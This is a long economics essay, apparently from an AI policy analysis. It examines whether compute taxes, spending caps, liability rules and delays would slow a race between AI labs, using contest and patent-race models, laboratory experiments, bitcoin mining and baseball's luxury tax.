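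The result depends on the highest effort always winning. Gale and Stegeman show that a politician can collect even more by keeping the favourite in and requiring it to beat everyone else by a set margin. The favourite then spends that margin on top of what it would otherwise have spent. Handicapping a leading lab could also intensify a race. In the example, a 150 per cent tax on the first lab alone would put it level with the second and raise total effort from 280 billion units to 400 billion. In a Tullock contest between the same two labs, such a tax would reduce total effort.

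A spending cap can raise total spending for the same reason, as Che and Gale found in *Caps on Political Lobbying*. If the prize is worth $1,000 billion to one lab and $400 billion to the other, a cap above $200 billion changes neither their average spending nor their odds of winning. With a cap just below $200 billion, both labs spend up to the cap, and the total rises from $280 billion to almost $400 billion. The stronger lab can no longer deter the weaker one by threatening to outspend it, and its chance of winning drops from 80 to 50 per cent. The total falls below $280 billion only if the cap is below $140 billion.

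Tighter caps can also bring in new competitors. If the third lab is free to enter, a cap of $130 billion holds total spending to $260 billion. A cap of $120 billion makes it worthwhile for the third lab to join, and the three then spend $360 billion. Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could raise total spending and shorten the expected time to an innovation.

This complicates the advice to use hard limits instead of taxes. In the two-lab contest, a uniform 50 per cent compute tax cuts effort by a third, while a cap anywhere between $140 billion and $200 billion increases it. A cap can raise the labs' total spending only because the prize is worth more to one lab than to the other.

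### Teams that only want to win

All these labs weigh their spending against the value of winning. People who worry about an AI race often imagine teams that want to win and treat money only as a means. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models such teams. Each team maximises its chance of building the first artificial general intelligence, a system that can solve problems of every kind as well as people can. Its only financial constraint is that it must expect to break even.

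If a team puts in effort x and all the teams together put in X, its chance of success is ax/(b + X). Here a is the best chance that its technology allows, and b measures how hard the problem is, since even a team with no rivals may fail. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs c, the team at least breaks even as long as X is no higher than a/c − b. Naudé and Dimitri call this the team's competition coefficient. The team with the highest coefficient raises its effort until it just breaks even, at which point any weaker team would lose money by joining. So only the most competitive team races, unless several teams tie for the highest coefficient.

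Take a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and c = 1, with a prize of $1,000 billion. The coefficient is 0.6, so the team spends $600 billion and has a 60 per cent chance of success. A rival with a = 0.7 and the same b and c has a coefficient of 0.5 and stays out.

A tax at rate t on the prize lowers the coefficient to (1 − t)a/c − b, and the team gives up only when t exceeds 1 − bc/a, which is 75 per cent in this case. The team cuts back long before that, so the high threshold gives the common argument less support than it seems to. A 10 per cent tax reduces the team's effort by 13 per cent. A 50 per cent tax reduces it by two thirds, to $200 billion, and lowers the chance of success to 40 per cent.

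A team that wants to win at any price but still has to cover its costs is more sensitive to them than a profit-maximising lab, and would respond even to a fixed fee. The lab pays a small fee out of its profit and carries on, but the team has no profit, because it has already spent everything it can on winning. Adding a $10 billion fee to the model forces the team to cut its spending on effort by about $13 billion to break even again.

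Rivals also gain if the favourite starts to care about profit. Without a rival, a profit-maximising favourite would spend only $200 billion, which leaves room for the weaker team to compete. When both compete, the weaker team spends about $412 billion in equilibrium and the favourite spends $88 billion.

Naudé and Dimitri think a ban on the race is infeasible, and they propose a tax on the winner that rises from zero for a friendly system to 100 per cent for the most dangerous one. They also want governments to buy AI research and offer second prizes for advanced systems that fall short of general intelligence. In their model, a second prize increases the effort of the teams that race, but they hope it will also keep the number of teams small. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more risks with safety when there are more of them.

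Naudé and Dimitri's model does not easily explain why several labs race each other. Under their result, more than one team races only if the strongest teams are exactly equal or the favourite is after profit. Yet they counted about half a dozen serious teams in 2018 and took this as support.

### Liability beyond a firm's assets

A developer's liability for harm is limited by what it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. His larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may also spend too little on safety.

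For an AI lab, this can turn a large expected cost into a small one. If racing carries a 2 per cent chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, the expected harm is $20 billion. A lab with $50 billion in assets can lose at most that much, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. The third lab in the earlier example, with its expected profit of $2.8 billion, would leave the race if it had to pay for the full expected harm, but would stay if it faced only the $1 billion. A leader with $400 billion in assets would face an expected cost of $8 billion. Unlike a flat fee, which is hardest on weak labs, liability therefore puts the least pressure on labs with the fewest assets.

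A lab that wins may have much more to lose than it did during the race, because a court could then seize part of the prize. This makes liability a stronger deterrent, unless the disaster that makes the lab liable also destroys the prize.

Insurance could in principle solve the problem, since an insurer would have to charge for the whole risk, but firms have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance. Such rules may lead firms to make better decisions about whether to engage in a risky activity and how much care to take, but they may also keep out firms with few assets, as a high entry fee would.

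A firm pays for any harm it causes under strict liability, but under a negligence rule it pays nothing if it took proper care. Shavell finds that this exemption gives firms a stronger reason to be careful, even some that couldn't pay for all the harm they might do. For a careful lab, a negligence rule adds only the cost of precautions to the cost of racing.

### How much liability would stop a race

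Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a disaster that would hurt every competitor, whoever caused it, does nothing to slow a race. In his model, two players decide whether to be the first to deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and that player wins a prize V. Otherwise, both players lose D.

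With a prize of $1,000 billion, a deployment cost of $100 billion, a 90 per cent chance of safety and a loss of $10,000 billion from a disaster, the player that deploys first expects to lose $200 billion. Its expected winnings are $900 billion, but it pays $100 billion to deploy and expects to lose $1,000 billion from the risk of disaster. If it waits and its rival deploys, it faces the same risk and wins nothing, so it expects to lose $1,000 billion. It therefore deploys. Its expected loss from disaster is the same whichever player deploys, so a bigger disaster wouldn't change its decision.

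Liability works differently because only the player that deploys pays it. Tan calculates that liability must be at least 2D ($20,000 billion in this example) for a player to deploy only when the expected benefits to both players outweigh the expected costs to both. A smaller liability would stop deployment at a prize of $1,000 billion, but it would still have to exceed $8,000 billion.

Tan wants players to put up this money in advance, for instance in an account held by an independent custodian. He concedes that posting 2D is impossible in practice, but says smaller amounts help because any liability raises the minimum prize that makes deploying first worthwhile. The effect may be slight, though. In the example, $100 billion of liability raises that minimum from $111 billion to $122 billion, still far below the $1,000 billion on offer. Tan accepts that a player may rationally forfeit its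 deposit to gain dominance.

These amounts are so large partly because in his equations a player pays the liability only if the system is unsafe, which is a 10 per cent chance here. Under his stricter written proposal, a player would forfeit the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. If the forfeit were certain, a deposit of just over $800 billion would be enough to stop deployment in the example. That is still most of the prize. Tan's players are also states, so whoever held their deposits would need authority over both states.

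A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's is even harder to deter, because a worse potential disaster gives it more reason to go first. If it thinks its rival's system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, letting the rival go first adds $1,000 billion to its expected loss from a disaster. The liability needed to stop it then rises from $8,000 billion to $18,000 billion.

Tan's other proposed remedy is to share the prize. In the example, promising the second-place player about 44 per cent of it removes the advantage of deploying first, without requiring a deposit. The share must be about 48 per cent to achieve the best outcome for the two players together.

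All of this assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose, before a race begins, whether to race. In their model, both players can settle on holding back if the cost of a disaster is greater than the advantage of moving first.

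## Races over time: leads, sunk money and months of delay

In the contests described so far, each lab chooses its effort once and then one lab wins. Real races take years, and labs can speed up, slow down or quit along the way. A tax may also come after they have spent most of what the race will cost them.

Economists first studied races over time as patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and only the first to make it gets the reward. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), a firm pays for all its research at the start, and paying more makes an early discovery more likely but never certain. In Lee and Wilde's 1980 paper, which has the same main title, firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. This change makes the race much more sensitive to costs.

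### Paying until somebody wins

Suppose a lab that uses x chip-hours a month makes the discovery at a monthly rate of h = x^a, where a is between 0 and 1. (A rate of 0.02 means roughly a 2 per cent chance in any month.) If a is 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its chip-hours to double its rate. Call the rivals' combined rate A. The lab's expected profit is then

(Vh − cx)/(A + h)

The numerator is the lab's expected gain per month, and dividing it by the total rate of discovery is the same as multiplying it by the expected length of the race. Online course notes titled *Lee,Wilde (1980)* (2010) also include a discount rate and a fixed cost in this formula. Both can reasonably be left out if there is no entry fee and the race is short enough that discounting matters little.

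One more chip-hour a month raises the lab's chance of winning and costs c, and it also brings the end of the race closer, which saves later spending. The lab keeps adding chip-hours until these effects balance. With n identical labs, that happens when

aV(n − 1)x^(a − 1) = c(n − a)

Solving for x gives each lab's effort:

x = [a(n − 1)V/((n − a)c)]^(1/(1 − a))

Substituting this into the profit formula gives a profit of V(1 − a)/(n − a). As in the static contest, profit doesn't depend on the price c, so a more expensive chip-hour drives nobody out of the race. Effort varies with V/c raised to the power 1/(1 − a), so it always rises more than proportionally with V/c.

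In an example with four labs, a prize of $1,000 billion and a = 0.5, the race lasts three years on average. Each lab spends about $36 billion a year, so it expects to spend $107 billion in total and make a profit of $143 billion. If the price of chip-hours rises by 50 per cent, each lab uses 56 per cent fewer chip-hours a month, and its yearly spending falls to $24 billion. The race then lasts four and a half years on average, so each lab's expected total spending and profit stay the same.

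The results vary a lot with a:

| Value of a | 10 per cent price rise: cut in monthly chip-hours | 10 per cent price rise: longer race | 50 per cent price rise: cut in monthly chip-hours | 50 per cent price rise: longer race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 per cent | 3 per cent | 42 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 0.5 | 17 per cent | 10 per cent | 56 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.75 | 32 per cent | 33 per cent | 80 per cent | 238 per cent |

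The strong claim fails here by a wider margin than in the static contest. Because returns diminish, slower research makes more progress per chip-hour, and a lab can slow down without falling behind if its rivals do the same. Even annual budgets fall, so the tax's effect would be visible from spending alone.

Firms in Loury's model pay at the start, so they can't spread their spending over time. Without discounting, the model reduces to a Tullock contest in which *a* measures how much a lead counts. The companion notes, *Loury (1979)* (2010), point out that the odds of winning in his model have the form of a contest. A 50 per cent price rise then cuts effort by a third, and with *a* = 0.5 the race lasts 22 per cent longer. AI labs probably fall between Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's. A lab that rents chips by the month can slow down as Lee and Wilde's firms do, while one that has committed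 to a data centre for years is closer to Loury's.

The two models also give opposite results when a rival leaves. If one of four labs quits, each of the other three raises its effort by 19 per cent in Loury's model but cuts it by 13 per cent in Lee and Wilde's.

### Money already spent

In both models, a lab has no reason to consider its past progress. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) say in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest isn't really a race, because past research doesn't affect a firm's current chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead.

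Where past work does count, a cost rise is less likely to deter a lab if it comes late in the project. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and the expected prize is $150 billion. If costs rise by 60 per cent before the lab begins, the project costs $160 billion and the lab does not start. If the same rise comes after the lab has spent $80 billion, the remaining work costs $32 billion instead of $20 billion. The lab carries on, because $32 billion is still far less than the expected prize.

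| Already spent | Left to spend at the old prices | Cost rise needed to stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 billion | 50 per cent |
| $20 billion | $80 billion | 88 per cent |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | 200 per cent |
| $80 billion | $20 billion | 650 per cent |

Once the lab has spent $80 billion, even a 300 per cent rise in the remaining cost, from $20 billion to $80 billion, wouldn't stop it. Finishing would bring its total spending to $160 billion for a $150 billion prize, a loss of $10 billion, but quitting would lose $80 billion. The lab rightly ignores the money it has already spent, so only the remaining cost can deter it. Continuing because of the money already spent would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

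Resale weakens this effect. If the $80 billion bought chips that the lab can sell for $40 billion, quitting is worth $40 billion, and a 450 per cent rise in costs is enough to stop the project. A tax on new chips would also raise the price of used ones, and if the resale value rose in step with costs, a 150 per cent rise would be enough. A tax on using chips would instead lower their resale value, because it would make old chips less attractive to buyers too.

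The argument also applies less to a lab whose spending grows quickly. If a lab tripled its budget every year, everything it had ever spent would come to about half of next year's budget, and it would have sunk nothing yet in the data centres it had still to start. If a tax arrives, sunk money is a good reason to expect the lab to finish a training run or building it has already started, but a poor reason to expect it to start the next one.

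### When laggards give up

Past work also creates leads. In the main example of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, and every active firm spends money at the same rate. One firm alone would make a profit, but two firms racing to the end would both lose money. The firm that started earlier, even by a day, then has the race to itself, because it will be the first to reach the point at which continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that, the follower cannot drive it out. The follower foresees this and quits at the outset, though its chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's.

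A cost rise can therefore change the number of racers abruptly. Both firms stay until costs rise enough to make a two-firm race unprofitable. The follower then leaves, and the leader carries on at the same speed because its pace is fixed in this example.

Followers stay longer if they have a chance to leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues also study races with a research stage and a development stage, where a firm that is behind may still finish research first. Suppose the prize is worth $150 billion. A firm in development spends $3 billion a month for a 5 per cent chance of winning, and a firm still in research spends $2 billion a month for a 5 per cent chance of moving on to development.

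If the leader reaches development while the follower is still in research, catching up would give the follower an even chance of the prize, worth $75 billion, at an expected cost of $30 billion. Catching up is therefore worth $45 billion. The follower has a 5 per cent chance of doing so each month, which is worth $2.25 billion, slightly more than the $2 billion it costs, so the follower stays. If all costs rise by 10 per cent, catching up is worth only $42 billion. The monthly chance is then worth $2.1 billion and costs $2.2 billion, so the follower quits. The leader's monthly chance of winning is worth $7.5 billion, so costs would have to rise by 150 per cent before it quit as well.

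In this example, the same cost increase can drive one firm out of the race and barely affect another, even though both face the same prices and want the same prize. How far a firm has fallen behind matters more than the size of the prize. Fudenberg and colleagues find that firms compete hard when they are nearly even, and that the others drop out when one pulls far enough ahead.

When firms see each other's research effort only after a delay, a follower has a reason to stay in the race because it can catch up before the leader reacts. As the delay shrinks, the race tends towards a monopoly again. According to the literature review in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) also studied how laggards become discouraged when firms can watch and respond to each other's progress.

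### Laggards who take more risk

A competitor that has fallen behind and can't or won't quit may gamble instead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a game about AI development and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, many times what a player could earn in a single round.

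A player that won or tied could still lose everything, and this risk rose with the number of times it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In effect, the risk was a form of liability that players who lost the race never faced.

Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether people played more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no difference, and people often chose Unsafe even at 90 per cent. Players in the 10 per cent group were somewhat more inclined to choose Unsafe, but after the first round this difference wasn't statistically significant either. This is the closest that the evidence on races over time comes to supporting the weak claim. But the penalty was uncertain and came at the end, so the result is weak evidence about a tax that a lab pays with every chip-hour.

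The result in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risk. The evidence is thin. The effect is only just significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe and its opponent Safe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The opponent's last move was a better predictor, since an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80 per cent.

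Older experiments on tournaments give better support to the idea that likely losers gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which people took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same AI race and found that responses to being ahead or behind varied from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but kept poor track of the state of the race, so the models' choices are weak evidence of how people or companies would behave.

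None of these experiments changed the price of effort, and their players couldn't leave. The theory of patent races suggests that competitors who fall behind often quit if they can. Higher costs could therefore affect safety in opposite ways, depending on whether they push a trailing lab out or leave it in the race but further behind, where it might respond by skipping tests.

### From lost chips to months

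A cut in chips delays a lab less than its size suggests, because the supply of computing power is growing quickly. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, a lab that loses a third of it must increase what remains by half to recover, which takes 3.5 months. If a lasting tax causes the cut, the delay stays at 3.5 months.

The table applies this to a lab that keeps its budget fixed when taxed, as in the basic Tullock contest. The last column uses Dwarkesh's estimate that a lab's computing power roughly triples every year.

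| Tax on compute | Cut in chip-hours | Months behind if compute doubles every six months | Months behind if compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 per cent | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 300 per cent | 75 per cent | 12.0 | 15.1 |

A government would have to double the price of chip-hours every six months to hold the lab's computing power constant. A tax that slowed the growth of compute would do more over time than one that only lowered its level. If compute doubled every seven months instead of six, the lab would fall another month behind every seven months and be five months behind after three years.

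A lab that is 3.5 months behind in computing power won't necessarily finish its research 3.5 months late. Gan calculates the delay for a period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research again varies with the square root of the compute used for it. If a lab cuts its research compute by a fraction, and so has a share s of what it would have had, the period lasts T months, where

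2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1)/√s

Halving research compute (s = 0.5) extends the period from 18 to 22.1 months. A one-third cut extends it to about 20.3 months, a delay of 2.3 months. This delay is shorter than 3.5 months because the research the lab does while its chip supply catches up still counts. In longer races the delay approaches 3.5 months but never exceeds it. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed, a one-third cut adds 3.1 months.

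These delays are small compared with those in Lee and Wilde's race, where a 50 per cent price rise with a = 0.5 would turn 18 months into 27. Gan's square root is the same as a = 0.5, so the difference comes from two other features of Lee and Wilde's model. The labs buy 56 per cent fewer chip-hours, not a third fewer, and nothing grows while they wait. The next table separates the two effects, starting each case from an 18-month race.

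| | Compute otherwise constant | Compute doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Labs use a third less | 22.0 months | 20.3 months |
| Labs use 56 per cent less | 27.0 months | 22.8 months |

Growth accounts for about four of the seven months' difference. The lab has more chips each month, so it makes up the shortfall faster and faster. In Gan's scenario, the lab needs 15 months to get halfway and 3 months for the other half. Lee and Wilde's race has no such growth, so each month of waiting counts the same.

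Which model is more accurate depends on whether compute would keep growing at the same speed despite the tax. Gan assumes that it would, and the six-month doubling is also an assumption. If labs' growth depends on investors who dislike higher costs, the delay would be longer.

A delay of a few months may still be worth having. Gan's scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, halving research compute delays the most dangerous systems by four months, which gives safety research more time and lowers that chance to about 66 per cent. The same delay would be worth less to someone who thinks the danger is much smaller.

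In the model, labs would prefer a much slower pace if they all slowed together. Three racing labs put half of their compute into research and finish in 18 months, while their jointly best pace would take 69 months. Each racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the lab's cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by at least 8.3 percentage points. Acting together, the labs would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. If a single lab slows to the jointly best pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the total risk reduction is 27 per cent of what a rule for everyone would achieve.

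Removing a lab has a larger effect in this model than making chips more expensive for every lab. Two labs take 27.7 months, compared with 18 for three. Most of that slowdown depends on Gan's baseline assumption that the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are, so with fewer labs each one takes more of it into account. If the hazard from each lab's own system stays fixed instead, by Gan's formula the 8.3 points fall only to 7.5 when a lab leaves, not to 5.0.

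Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. It provides for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Audits are largely a fixed cost, so a lab that pays for them still gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

### Stopping only if the rival stops

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would give up a dangerous race. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could wipe out the profits of both, and this risk doesn't fall as the technology improves. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

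A firm compares the percentage by which a little more progress would raise its profits with the risk of disaster while it makes that progress. Early on, the gain is larger, so the firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, the risk is larger, and each firm would like to stop, but only if the other stops too, because a firm that stops alone loses its customers to its rival while the danger continues.

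In one of their examples, each firm's share of the market depends on its lead. If the time unit is a year, the prize grows by 30 per cent a year as a firm's technology improves, and the disaster rate starts at 20 per cent a year and grows by 40 per cent a year. With a moderately strong contest for market share, the firms stop after 3.5 years at the latest. If their shares didn't depend on technology, they would stop after one year. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 years.

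The model does not include the price of compute, but it shows which costs could matter. A tax that takes the same percentage of profits at every level of technology has no effect, because it leaves the percentage gain from further progress unchanged. A cost that grows as the technology advances reduces that gain. If such a cost cut the prize's growth from 30 to 20 per cent a year, the latest stopping time would fall from 3.5 to 3.1 years. The effect grows gradually with the cost, with no threshold.

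All this assumes that each firm sees at once when the other stops. A firm that reaches the latest stopping time can then safely stop, since it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, the first to stop may wait a long time for its rival to follow. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the delay is short, the firms overshoot by a short time, because each would prefer the other to stop first.

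Trust matters even more. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may both stop or both race for ever, and neither is prepared to stop first. With enough trust, two firms that are both willing to stop will probably do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing firms face a disaster about once a year on average and news takes two years to arrive. Disaster is avoidable there only if each firm thinks there is at least a 9 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Above about 17 per cent, a firm does better to stop first if its rival seems likely to hold out. These thresholds are low because the danger is so extreme, and they would be higher if it were milder.

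Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make a firm less willing to stop, because it may prefer to keep racing until it finds out. If there is an 8 per cent chance that the rival is willing to stop, the equilibrium in which both stop together disappears once the average delay in finding out falls below about 2.3 years. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about seven months.

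This means a government levy can deter a firm by changing what it believes its rival will do. If the race was already so dangerous that both firms wanted to stop, a levy that made one visibly stop could lead the other to stop too. The levy wouldn't stop either firm if both paid it quietly and each expected the other to carry on.

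## What happened in other contests when costs rose

Frontier AI offers no clean test of these predictions, because nobody has raised chip prices for every leading lab while holding everything else constant. The four contests below come closer. Each is best suited to testing one of the predictions, and each differs from an AI race in ways that limit what it can show.

### Lottery tickets in the laboratory

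In a typical contest experiment, each subject receives some tokens and spends as many as they like on lottery tickets for a prize. Every ticket has the same chance of winning, and nobody gets back the tokens they spend. With four players, a prize of 160 tokens and a price of one token per ticket, the Tullock contest model predicts that each player buys 30 tickets.

*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018), a review of the field, reports that players commonly spend well above the equilibrium. They typically overspend by about half, though results range from less than the prediction to more than double it. A player who pays 45 tokens instead of the predicted 30 for a one-in-four chance of winning 160 loses 5 tokens on average, because that chance is worth only 40.

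The same review finds that players still respond to most changes in the direction the theory predicts. They spend more when the prize is larger and less when they face more rivals, and unequal players compete less hard than equal ones. When experimenters added an entry fee and gave players different costs, entry and effort both fell, as the theory predicts.

None of this establishes that effort falls in proportion as its price rises. Experimenters usually keep the price of a ticket at one token and change the prize instead. In theory the two changes are equivalent, since effort depends only on the prize divided by the price, but people who overspend may respond to them differently. Suppose players value the pleasure of winning at 80 tokens. They then compete as if the 160-token prize were worth 240, which would explain the 45 tickets. Doubling the prize to 320 tokens raises their purchases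 to only 75, an increase of two thirds. Raising the ticket price by 50 per cent cuts purchases from 45 to 30, which is fully proportional to the price increase. An experiment that varied only the prize would therefore make these players look less sensitive to price than they are.

Players who overspend because they habitually budget 45 tokens would also cut back by a third, while those who habitually buy 45 tickets whatever the price would not cut back at all. Laboratory overspending therefore shows that people race harder than they should, but not that they ignore costs.

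Habit probably matters. When experimenters gave players more tokens to bid with but kept the equilibrium bid the same, bids rose at first, then fell when the budget became very large. The sums in these experiments are also small. The pleasure of winning might have less influence on a board of directors deciding whether to spend billions, or it might have more.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is close to the same lottery played for real money. Miners' machines repeat a calculation called a hash, and each hash is a lottery ticket. About every ten minutes, one miner wins a batch of new coins. When total computing power rises, the software lowers each hash's chance of winning, so the number of coins paid out per day stays roughly the same. With many miners, the Tullock formula predicts that together they spend almost the whole prize. Total computing power then equals the prize divided by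 the cost of a hash, so it should halve if the prize halves.

Bitcoin's prize for adding a block (a batch of transactions) to the record halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. On 11 May 2020 it fell from 12.5 coins to 6.25. In *Miners’ Reward elasticity and Stability of Competing Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, Kawaguchi and Noda used data from before and after that halving to estimate how computing power responds to the reward per hash (one attempt to win a block). They found an elasticity of 0.63, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the reward per hash cuts computing power by about 0.63 per cent.

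When a halving leads some miners to switch off, each remaining hash becomes more likely to win, so the reward per hash partly recovers. Allowing for this, an elasticity of 0.63 with respect to the reward per hash becomes 0.63 divided by 1.63, or about 0.39, with respect to the whole prize. A halving then cuts computing power by about 23 per cent, with a range of roughly 19 to 27 per cent because of statistical uncertainty in the estimate. Miners therefore responded clearly, but by less than half as much as the basic formula predicts.

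Much of the gap probably comes from the machines, which Kawaguchi and Noda treat as fixed. A miner that has already paid for a machine saves only the running costs, mostly electricity, by switching it off. The response matches a Tullock contest in which costs rise with effort to the power 2.6, an exponent within the range in the earlier table of tax rates. The response should come closer to proportional over the several years it takes to wear out and replace the machines.

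A higher electricity price should have the same effect as a smaller prize, because a miner who has already paid for machines compares the reward for each hash with the cost of the electricity it uses. On these estimates, a 50 per cent rise in every miner's electricity price would cut computing power by about 14 per cent. That figure is extrapolated from the halving of the reward, not measured from an actual rise in electricity prices.

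*An Economic Analysis of Difficulty Adjustment Algorithms in Proof-of-Work Blockchain Systems* (Noda, Okumura and Hashimoto, 2020) models miners that pause when the expected reward drops below a shutdown point. A small rise in costs therefore makes no difference to a single machine unless it takes the machine below that point. But machines vary, so as costs rise a mine's computing power declines in small steps, and the whole industry's declines almost smoothly. Suppose a mine has ten machines, which use between $1 and $10 of electricity a day in steps of $1, and each earns $8.50 a day. The mine runs eight. If electricity becomes 20 per cent more expensive, the eighth machine costs $9.60 a day and the mine switches it off, while the other seven stay on.

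Kawaguchi and Noda also studied two smaller currencies, Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin SV, which miners can produce with the same machines as Bitcoin. The computing power devoted to them is far more sensitive to the reward, with elasticities of 5.4 and 4.9, because miners can switch to Bitcoin if the reward is too low. An AI lab that could move its data centres to an untaxed country would be in a similar position.

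Costs also affect who mines. *Bitcoin Mining as a Contest* (Dimitri, 2017) presents a model in which a larger reward makes miners use more energy but doesn't change who chooses to mine, which depends on how their costs compare. High-cost competitors are shut out much more easily in a crowded contest than in one with a few labs. A third lab can compete with two equal leaders even if its unit cost is nearly twice theirs, but a miner facing 100 equal miners can compete only if its cost is less than about 1 per cent above theirs.

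Harper and Farahani calculate in *The Halving Since The Halving* that the coins earned by a given amount of computing power have halved again since bitcoin's April 2024 halving, from about 0.0008 to 0.0004 a day for each quadrillion hashes per second. The daily payout of new coins didn't change over that period, so total computing power must have roughly doubled. According to *Bitcoin Mining Economics in 2026*, a page from Spark, a company that sells bitcoin services, computing power dipped slightly within weeks of the halving, then resumed its climb as new machines arrived and the price of bitcoin rose. Spark also reports that the shake-out favoured large miners with cheap electricity and modern hardware. Because the value of a coin and the cost of a hash were changing too, the growth in total computing power doesn't show that halving the prize had no effect.

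The main difference between mining and an AI race is that mining has no finish line. The prize is money, everyone knows its size, and a miner who stops today can start again next week without having fallen behind. Miners also know the date of each halving years ahead and can buy fewer machines in advance, so comparing the weeks before and after a halving may miss part of its effect.

### Baseball's luxury tax

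Major League Baseball taxes clubs whose payrolls pass a threshold, which was $241 million in 2025. The rate rises with the size of the excess and the number of consecutive years a club has paid, according to CBS Sports' *Dodgers rack up record-smashing $169 million luxury tax bill*. A club taxed for at least the third straight year pays 50 per cent on the first $20 million over the threshold, 62 per cent on the next $20 million, 95 per cent on the $20 million after that, and 110 per cent on the rest.

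The Los Angeles Dodgers had a taxable payroll of $417.3 million in 2025, $176.3 million over the threshold, and those rates produced a record tax bill of $169.4 million. Each extra dollar of salary cost them $2.10, including tax. According to the Associated Press' *Dodgers to pay record $169M luxury tax*, it was their fifth straight year of paying the tax, and they had just won their second straight championship. The New York Mets paid $91.6 million, bringing their four-year total to $320.3 million, and missed the playoffs.

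Major League Baseball's luxury tax looks like a clear example of the common argument, with rich teams paying a very high tax and carrying on. The number of teams paying it also hardly changed, going from eight (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023) to nine (Blum, *World Series champion Dodgers top MLB luxury tax at $103 million*, 2024) and staying at nine (Dodger Blue, *Dodgers Part Of Record Total MLB Luxury Tax Payments For 2025 Season*, 2025).

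Some clubs that paid the luxury tax didn't pay it every year. Yardbarker's *Nine Teams Exceeded Luxury Tax Threshold In 2025* lists the Dodgers, Mets, Yankees, Phillies and Rangers as having paid for at least three years running. The San Diego Padres and Toronto Blue Jays paid in 2023 and 2025 but aren't on that list, so they must have stayed under the threshold in 2024.

| Club | Tax for 2023 | Paid for 2024? | Tax for 2025 |
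|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgers | $19.4 million | Yes | $169.4 million |
| Mets | Nearly $101 million | Yes | $91.6 million |
| Yankees | $32.4 million | Yes | $61.8 million |
| Phillies | $7.0 million | Yes | $56.1 million |
| Padres | $39.7 million | No | $7.0 million |
| Blue Jays | $5.5 million | No | $13.6 million |

A year under the threshold resets a club's rate to the lowest level, which gave the Padres and Blue Jays a good reason to dip below it. Other clubs stop close to the line. The Rangers' 2025 bill of $190,000 implies that they were only about $380,000 over, on a payroll of $241 million, and the Astros and Red Sox paid $1.5 million each. Twenty-one clubs paid nothing. The four largest payers accounted for about 94 per cent of the roughly $403 million the league collected.

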